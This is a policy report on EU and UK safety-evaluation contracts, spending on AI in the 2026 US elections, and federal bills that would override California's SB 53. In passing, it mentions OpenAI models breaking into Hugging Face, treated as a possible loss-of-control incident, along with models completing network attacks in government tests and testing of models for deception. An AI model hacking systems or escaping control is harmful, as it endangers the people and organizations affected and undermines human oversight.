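A small organization may have the most influence through the thresholds it writes. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) that the AI Office can now demand access but still relies partly on companies' own criteria for what is safe. If the office adopted a threshold that a contractor wrote, officials would have their own criterion, which they could apply to every company's models.

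### From a test result to a model's release

Suppose SecureBio finds that a new model gives beginners reliable help with growing a dangerous virus. Several things have to happen before the finding affects the model's release:

1. SecureBio checks the result. It can use the public version if the model is on sale, but it needs the company's permission or the AI Office's legal powers to test an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards.
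2. FAR.AI's group reports the finding to the AI Office. The group has no power over the company itself.
3. Officials decide whether they believe the result. They can demand documents under Article 91 or evaluate the model themselves.
4. The office raises the problem with the company, which may add safeguards or hold back the model voluntarily.
5. If the company does too little, the Commission can make a formal request under Article 93. A company that refuses could face a fine.

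The finding can change what the company sells only if the company acts voluntarily or receives a request under Article 93. Voluntary action seems more likely, since the AI Office prefers informal talks and a company would rather fix a problem than fight over it in public. Either way, the model may already have been on sale for months.

Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reports that the program could lead to compulsory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU. A contractor's finding could then block a release. But the AI Act's negotiators refused to require outside audits before release, so compulsory audits would probably need a new rule.

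The contracts are also recent. FAR.AI's group announced its award in February 2026, and Capgemini did not announce its own until November, months after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Any early success might not be public, because a company that added safeguards after a confidential conversation with the AI Office would have little reason to announce it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, previously the AI Safety Institute) has tested frontier models for longer. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In December OpenAI's models beat the UK's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking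 test in five hours* (2026). Neither result is known to have led to a delay or restriction, so even alarming findings from a government's own testers don't necessarily change a release.

### British and American contracts

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs AISI, hired SaferAI in October 2025 to review the institute's methods for assessing risk. The contract was worth £63,542.92, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). SaferAI was the only bidder, and the department said it held no competition because of an "absence of competition for technical reasons". Its explanation repeats almost the same words. The contract put a very small organization in a position to criticize how a much larger government institute judges AI models.

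DSIT explained its decision much better when it gave Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, a £720,000 contract for the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report. A minister had appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and DSIT wanted the report's writers to be accountable to him. It argued in *International Resource* (2025) that only a contract with Mila, Bengio's own institute, could achieve this. It also called Mila a global leader in AI safety research and prepared an assessment of possible conflicts of interest.

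Mila's contract is more than 11 times as large as SaferAI's, but it is weaker evidence for the influence of small organizations. DSIT doesn't classify Mila as a small or medium-sized enterprise, and the contract pays for a report rather than tests of particular companies' models. The contract mainly shows how much one famous scientist's reputation can matter to a government buyer.

AISI has also bought tests indirectly. AISI (2025) describes a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. The institute wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations" it could use. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* names the supplier as Smarter Society. Someone searching the contract records for a particular safety organization could therefore miss any money it received from the fund.

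AISI received 18 bids in 2025 when it sought a research partner on cyber and autonomous capabilities, so not every British contract went to a supplier the government had already chosen. The official form still lists this contract, like SaferAI's, as an award without a published call for competition, because AISI bought through an existing purchasing system.

Less information is available about the United States. SecureBio won a contract for similar biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before it joined the European project, but did not announce the value. American demand seems to be growing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it planned to open a Washington office in June 2026 because of "significantly increased US government interest". The office would cover government procurement,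 among other subjects.

### Conflicts of interest

A small organization that earns much of its income from one agency has a reason not to criticize that agency. SaferAI, for example, might hesitate to complain publicly that the AI Office was too lenient with a company. Having other customers reduces this pressure. SaferAI has worked for Britain as well as the EU, and SecureBio for the United States. A three-year contract also gives more protection than one that officials must renew every year. Donations can help too, though donors have their own interests.

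A more awkward problem is that several contractors helped shape the rules they are now paid to enforce. Technopolis Group supported the AI Office in preparing the Code of Practice, SaferAI took part in the drafting, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) helped write the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described all six lots of the tender and their total value before the Code was finished, so anyone who hoped to bid could have seen that stricter testing duties might lead to more paid work.

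There is no evidence that anyone wrote the Code with this in mind, and a share of €1.8 million over three years would be a small incentive. Few people understand both the dangers and the rules, so if the AI Office excluded everyone who worked on the Code, it would lose some of the best candidates. It would be more sensible to publish these connections and have an unconnected expert review each threshold.

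The same problem could become more serious if the AI Office encourages embedded evaluation, in which outsiders spend an extended period inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 to propose how this should work. It cites papers by GovAI and Apollo Research as examples. These groups know the subject well, but evaluators would gain customers if the office came to expect companies to use them.

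Evaluators also have a reason to keep companies happy, because much of their work depends on access that companies grant voluntarily. An organization that publishes a harsh report on one model may not get access to the next one. Because the AI Office can insist on access, Article 92 should weaken this pressure when the office orders the test, but it does much less when a company chooses its own evaluator.

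The AI Office is working on a partial answer, a scoring system for external evaluators that it discussed with experts from 19 organizations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need the right skills and freedom from managerial, financial or operational influence by the company whose model they test. The office is also considering rotation and cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators. A financial test alone would miss evaluators who take no money from a company but badly want access to its next model.

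### What the records leave out

The British notices give the buyer, the supplier and the price, in SaferAI's case to the penny. The European announcements are less precise about money. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the work and names all six organizations, but does not state the final price or how they will divide it.

The new European tests are deliberately secret, which makes them harder to cheat on and may keep dangerous biological details out of circulation. But secrecy also prevents independent scientists from checking whether the questions are sound. A badly designed test could lead officials to clear a dangerous model or restrict a safe one, and outsiders would have trouble spotting the mistake.

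Secrecy also makes it nearly impossible to measure how much government contracts multiply a small evaluator's influence. To show that SecureBio's test changed a model, a researcher would need the contractor's report, the AI Office's messages to the model's developer, and the developer's account of its decision, none of which appear in a contract notice. The AI Office has a similar problem when it chooses evaluators, and has asked experts how to judge an evaluator's track record when confidentiality agreements cover much of its work.

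## Spending records: the industry's campaign against AI safety laws and its results

In August 2025, a month before California's legislature passed SB 53, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI regulation. The network spent more than $8 million in 2026 against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost his race for Congress, but the winner also supported the act. In November the network lost all three competitive races it had chosen. Groups that favor stronger AI rules had also raised large sums, and they outspent the industry side on candidates for Congress. The fight now required far more money than the small safety organizations that had helped start it could afford.

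### Leading the Future

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had opposed SB 1047, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Brockman planned to give the same amount again but withdrew the offer, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

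The network has one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, pays for advertisements about legislation and does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Leading the Future wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. According to The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, the group also aims "to quash a philosophical debate" within the technology industry about whether AI might overpower humanity, the debate that gave rise to small AI safety organizations.

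It is unclear how much the network raised. It launched with about $100 million, but this probably included pledges, because The Texas Tribune (2026) put the amount raised by the end of 2025 at just over $50 million. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later the public radio station WYSU (2026) put the figure for Leading the Future at more than $75 million.

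In separate state campaigns, super PACs funded by Meta were ready to spend $65 million on candidates for state office, and Meta and Google together created a $10 million group for California's legislative races, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### The race for New York's 12th district

In November 2025, when Governor Hochul had yet to decide whether to sign the RAISE Act, Leading the Future named Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, as its first target. A spokesperson for the network called him "a hypocrite pushing policies that would undermine America's ability to lead" in AI, according to Good Morning America. Bores replied that his opponents were a few Trump donors who had made billions from AI and wanted no regulation.

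The attacks brought Bores allies, including Public First, a rival network that supports AI safeguards and spent heavily on his behalf. Chris Larsen, a billionaire crypto investor, started a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million backing him, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Groups on the safety side spent $19 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the combined total at $21.3 million, but it covered only the two main networks.

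Bores lost on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. No AI group had spent heavily for Lasher, but he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, and observers had expected him to win. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Lasher's win was a poor result for Leading the Future because he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He also supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). At most, the network had helped one of the law's supporters defeat its author, and it did not celebrate publicly.

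Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that the reaction to them brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". This may be partly true, since the attacks made him nationally known. But the safety side also spent $19 million promoting him, more than twice what the industry spent attacking him, and that much advertising would raise the profile of almost any state legislator.

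### Public First, Guardrails Alliance and individual donors

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network. The network's super PACs are Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans), and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and had given $40 million by the election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First PAC. The company barred the use of its gifts for election campaigns, according to Sledge. This restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for policy education can spend more of its other donations on elections. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in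 the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Its organizers credited a growing reaction against the industry's attacks on candidates, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The organizers have an interest in this explanation, but at least one donor independently gave the same reason. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would scare politicians into silence.

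Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance with backing from technology workers. The group, which also had support from two teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million by October. It tries to make the AI industry's money a liability for any politician who takes it, and it opposes some Democrats as well as Republicans. Some Democrats complained that this could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

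Few of these groups are small AI safety organizations. Public First's budget is far larger than Encode's, and Guardrails campaigns on workers' rights and the power of billionaires as well as AI safety.

### Money raised and money spent

| | Industry side | Side favoring stronger rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced fundraising | More than $140 million (Leading the Future and affiliates, April 2026) | More than $80 million (Public First Action, June); $11.7 million (Guardrails Alliance, October) |
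| Cash at the end of June | $31.5 million in Leading the Future's main account | About $2.5 million in four super PACs |
| Recorded spending on federal races to November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

The industry raised more money, but its opponents spent more on candidates. Gage takes the spending figures from a tracker run by the publication Transformer (2026), which adds up the groups' reports to the Federal Election Commission. The figures cover payments for or against particular candidates and predate the post-election reports due on December 3. According to Stan, another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, shows a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

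The safety side's lead may not extend to total political spending. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. If the starting figure is right, it spent about $80 million, nearly three times the whole industry side's recorded spending on federal candidates. Staff, state races and advertisements about legislation would account for part of the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that *The Intercept*, which published Sledge's analysis, also found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. It is unclear how much of that money already appears in the trackers' totals.

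Spending totals also depend on who counts as "industry". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That figure includes Anthropic's donations, which funded supporters of AI safety laws.

All of these sums are far larger than the budgets of small safety organizations. The industry's recorded spending was almost 12 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2024, the year of SB 1047.

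### The November results

| Group | Races | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Backed Republicans in three competitive races (South Carolina's Senate seat and House seats in Montana and North Carolina) | Lost all three |
| Leading the Future | Backed candidates in safe seats, and the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida | Won |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group | Backed Republicans for the Senate in Maine, Michigan and Iowa | Lost all three |
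| Public First | Backed Scott Wiener and three other Democrats | Won all four |
| Public First | Backed five Republicans | Lost four; Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic campaigners | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

These results come from Gage, whose list covers the most prominent races. Guardrails and Tomorrow Together celebrated eleven victories in eleven attempts, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the record counts him twice and covers ten politicians.

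Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Spending figures for a single race can be uncertain. Press reports put the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while the Transformer tracker recorded $3.2 million.

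Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Pelosi was one of the best-known critics of SB 1047. The two bills clearly didn't end Wiener's career, but Public First can't take much credit for his win, because San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any case and Wiener had represented the city for years.

Leading the Future had looked more successful earlier in the year. Of the 28 candidates it had backed by July, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The candidate who lost was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. AI and crypto companies together spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in that state and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

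A super PAC can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. This spending may still earn goodwill from the winners, even if it didn't change the results.

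### Why the Democratic wave hides the effect of the money

Democrats took control of both the House and the Senate, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They gained more than 40 House seats. In a year like that, groups that back Republicans in close races will mostly lose and groups that attack them will mostly win, whether or not their advertisements persuade anyone.

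The records of the largest political groups show how strong this effect was. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, put all of its $281.5 million behind winners, while SLF PAC, its Republican counterpart, put 3 percent of its $345.1 million behind winners. Differences in advertising quality cannot plausibly explain the whole gap. The AI groups' $72.3 million was less than 2 percent of the roughly $4 billion of outside spending on the scorecard.

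Public First's record supports the same conclusion, since the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry's Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by the safety side's Public First.

The wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, the Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails opposed. His race is therefore a better test than the Republican losses, but it is only one race, and an incumbent can lose for many reasons. A more convincing study would compare each candidate with members of the same party in similar districts where no AI group spent money. Even that comparison would be biased, because the groups chose their races partly by guessing who would win.

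Public anger about AI may have mattered more than any group's money. In an exit poll reported by Gage, 56 percent of respondents rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on how they voted. Data centers also lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But the poll question combined AI with data centers, and a voter who worries about a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about safety frameworks for frontier models. In June, Rogelberg cited research that ranked AI 29th among 39 issues by importance to voters.

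Sledge's analysis, published just before the election, found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future disagrees and says it will return in 2028.

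### Pressure on the organizations themselves

Some of the pressure on small organizations came through the courts. In August 2025, while legislators were still working on SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin said the company wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, Goldman reported in Fortune that October. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself, the Midas Project and other nonprofits that had criticized the company.

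OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its defense against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop its corporate restructuring. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. Jason Kwon of OpenAI said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied that he funded them.

This explanation fits some of the requests better than others. A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask who funds an organization that supports its opponent. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed a lawyer's messages to state legislators during negotiations over a safety bill. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI's executives planned the subpoenas to weaken SB 53, and the bill passed a few weeks later. But answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, and Encode had three full-time employees.

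A second wave of pressure came from President Trump's allies in September 2026. Senior administration figures attacked effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety work, and cast effective altruists as an enemy (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*; Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*). Trump's allies also tried to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

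Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, traced the funding of several organizations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. Questions about funding are fair to ask of any group that calls itself independent, even when the people asking have political motives.

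Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups were behind much of this, spreading the accusations to persuade the public that AI is best left unregulated. He runs one of the organizations under pressure, so he isn't a neutral witness. He also dates the surge to a widely publicized resignation, which would make it a response to that event more than to any law. The administration had a further quarrel with Anthropic over military contracts.

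### Did the safety laws cause the campaign?

The choice of Bores is the best evidence that they did. Leading the Future had hundreds of candidates to choose from for its first target, and it picked the author of a frontier safety law. It did not target Lasher, who had only co-sponsored the same law. This suggests that the network wanted to make an example of a leader, as Adam Kovacevich argues in Rogelberg. Kovacevich heads the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed SB 53. He thinks campaigns like this one are partly meant to warn other politicians what happens if they regulate AI without the industry's input.

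Leading the Future could have been a response to SB 1047, which had passed both houses of California's legislature a year before the group launched, or to the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had already passed. It can't have been a response to Newsom's signing of SB 53, because it launched before that bill passed.

Other evidence suggests that much of the money would have come anyway. AI companies and executives began spending heavily on politics in late 2024, joining other industries in giving to Trump's inauguration, according to Campaign Legal Center. They then followed the crypto industry's tested method of building a very large fund to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties. An industry with companies worth close to a trillion dollars would probably have copied this method eventually. Leading the Future also objects to state AI laws in general, not only those about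 catastrophic risk. The Next Web (2026) links the industry's election campaign to the Senate's removal of a provision that would have overridden state AI laws.

The safety laws therefore probably affected the campaign's timing and targets more than its total size. The $8.1 million spent against Bores, about 29 percent of the industry side's recorded spending, is the part easiest to trace to a particular law. Without the RAISE Act, the network might have spent that money against someone else.

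The campaign would weaken the multiplier if it made future laws less likely. There is little sign of this in the elections so far. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, and Wiener is going to Congress. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state senate race after refusing to back down on AI safety despite White House pressure to drop a transparency bill. But a legislator might decide not to introduce a bill after reading that $8 million was spent on attack advertisements, and spending records would not show that decision.

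Kovacevich blames Anthropic for the campaign, not the small organizations. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to the company's growing support for AI legislation. Without that support, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." His trade group has fought such laws, and he offers no document or statement from a donor to support the claim. If he is right, Encode and its fellow sponsors could have passed their bills with less opposition without Anthropic's involvement, but they would also have lost their most powerful corporate ally.

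## Legislative records: attempts to override or delay the rules

By early December 2026, no attempt to override or delay the rules had removed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU's duties for general-purpose models. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws that would have put no federal safety rules in their place. A year later, the members of Congress who wanted to override state laws were proposing federal duties copied partly from SB 53. EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the AI Act but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule.

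| US attempt | Effect on state laws | Federal duties compared with SB 53's | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium (2025) | Blocks most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five | None | Senate removed it |
| President's order (December 2025) | Lawsuits and financial pressure | None | SB 53 still in force |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Similar, plus audits | Sponsors replaced its frontier rules with the FRONTIER Act |
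| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Permanently overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Mostly stronger | No vote; sponsors revising it |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Overrides state AI laws | Duty of care and a power to block models, both absent from SB 53 | No text published by mid-September |

### The moratorium

The moratorium was part of the 2025 budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI. California's legislature was still working on SB 53 at the time, so the state might have passed a law it could not enforce.

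The 99–1 vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Encode claims some credit, but state officials and child-safety campaigners also fought the moratorium, and the vote doesn't show whose arguments mattered.

Republican leaders then tried to add an override to the annual defense bill but dropped that too. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

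### The president's order

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. That is harder when Congress has refused to pass a statute on the subject.

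In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since replaced that law with requirements that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls less onerous and more friendly to business. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but legislators had already postponed the law once before the order was issued. There is no known federal lawsuit against SB 53.

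The White House also released a framework in March 2026 for the legislation it wanted from Congress. It would let states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and decide how their own agencies use AI. But it would bar them from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. SB 53 is one state law that regulates AI development.

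### An override with duties attached

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that she was moved by the hacking ability of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April 2026.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published on June 4, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from SB 53. It would also require independent audits, which SB 53 does not require.

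In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft's text did not distinguish this from ordinary preemption.

It was unclear how many other laws the phrase covered. Bullock expected judges to look at what a law did in practice, whatever its wording. He drew a comparison with a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Only the federal government could regulate how slaughterhouses operated, and the sales ban in effect regulated their operations. By the same reasoning, a state law on child safety in chatbots might be struck down if companies could comply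 only by retraining their models.

Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. He argued that as AI becomes more dangerous, states will probably pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override.

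Other safety advocates were more critical of the draft. Brad Carson, who is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and co-leads the Public First network, called the override a "generational mistake". His group had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said these provisions did not justify overriding the states.

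### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised, narrower bill in late July, with two more sponsors from each party. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum and Roll Call for the June draft. For the new bill, it draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

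| Subject | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Public safety framework | Required | Required | Required, with federal minimum standards |
| Independent audits | None | Every six months | Every year, plus ongoing assessment of the very largest developers |
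| Theft of a model | Report if it causes death or injury | Report without waiting for harm | Report without waiting for harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | Protects employees who report violations of federal AI law | No route for reporting violations |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | Same; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
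| Power to halt a model | None | Court orders against violations | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |

The new definition of a large developer would include some companies that SB 53's definition does not. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned $100 million would have the main federal duties, while California would treat it as a smaller developer. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organization to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

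Under the emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge an order in court.

On June 12, with no such law in place, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access. Bullock criticized the lack of due process and thought the legal basis was questionable. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would limit the government's power as well as extend it.

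The definition of a reportable incident also includes "loss of control" of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but it could plausibly cover the break-in at Hugging Face that month, which fell below California's threshold.

The fines are harder to compare. If a company failed to publish a document for 30 days, the federal fine could reach $30 million, while a California court might count one violation and limit the fine to $1 million. But the Future of Privacy Forum thought the June draft might be less strict than the state laws, because the Forum read the daily figure as a cap, which those laws don't clearly have.

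#### Weaknesses in the bill

According to ARI, the bill would override the state laws on the day it took effect, although the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill also gives large developers up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. During that year, they might have no state or federal duty to publish a framework.

The override has no end date, whereas the one in the June draft would have expired after three years. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. Likewise, only California's legislature can change SB 53's threshold, but it has so far acted faster than Congress.

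ARI also objected that developers would make the first decision about releasing a risky model. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a company that wants to sell the model has a reason to overestimate the benefits. The licensed assessors are meant to check the company's estimate. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so an assessor's main penalty for careless work would be losing its license.

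### What seven weeks of objections changed

| Request or objection | Who made it | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the override to frontier safety laws | Bullock | Mostly met |
| Clear consequences when an auditor finds poor precautions | Bullock | Partly met: emergency orders for imminent risks |
| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Bullock | Not met |
| Don't override state laws | ARI, Alliance for Secure AI | Refused |

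Bullock changed his mind about the proposal. In late July he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws and thought it would be hard to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "very much a step in the right direction". Secure AI Now and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) each called it the strongest federal proposal so far, but AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

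These comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. ARI remained much more critical, although it welcomed some of the changes. The Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, also praised the bill. Encode and a group on the other side of the election fight both found something to like in it, which is usually a good sign for a compromise.

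The record supports a modest claim of influence. AI safety advocates objected to the broad override in June, and the sponsors narrowed it in July. But child-safety advocates had also objected, so the sponsors had another reason to change it. The AI safety groups' more distinctive request, for better whistleblower protection, failed completely.

### Would a federal law erase SB 53 or extend it?

The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, says the override is meant to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations", and the official summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Letting existing laws survive would defeat that purpose, although the summary's reference to "new substantive obligations" might suggest that they would. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since the summary lists only transparency, audits and incident reports.

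On the pessimistic reading, the sponsors of SB 53 would lose their law and depend on a federal agency that might not enforce its replacement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, according to Bullock. States would also lose the chance to improve on one another's laws. Illinois has already gone further than California by requiring outside audits, but under the FRONTIER Act no state could go further still on disclosure, audits or incident reports.

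The optimistic reading is that SB 53 became a minimum that a federal bill had to match. In 2025 Obernolte supported a moratorium that would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing", in Bullock's words. By July 2026 he was sponsoring audits and emergency powers that went well beyond anything California had enacted. State laws probably contributed to this shift, because they gave companies a reason to want a single national rule and Congress tested wording to copy. But Mythos also contributed, by Trahan's account, so the sponsors of SB 53 can't claim all the credit.

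Copying SB 53's duties into federal law would add little by itself, since SB 53 already applies to nearly all the leading American developers. Any gain would have to come from provisions that go beyond SB 53 and from stronger enforcement. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare outline of its safety practices. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could demand more, which California has no realistic way to do.

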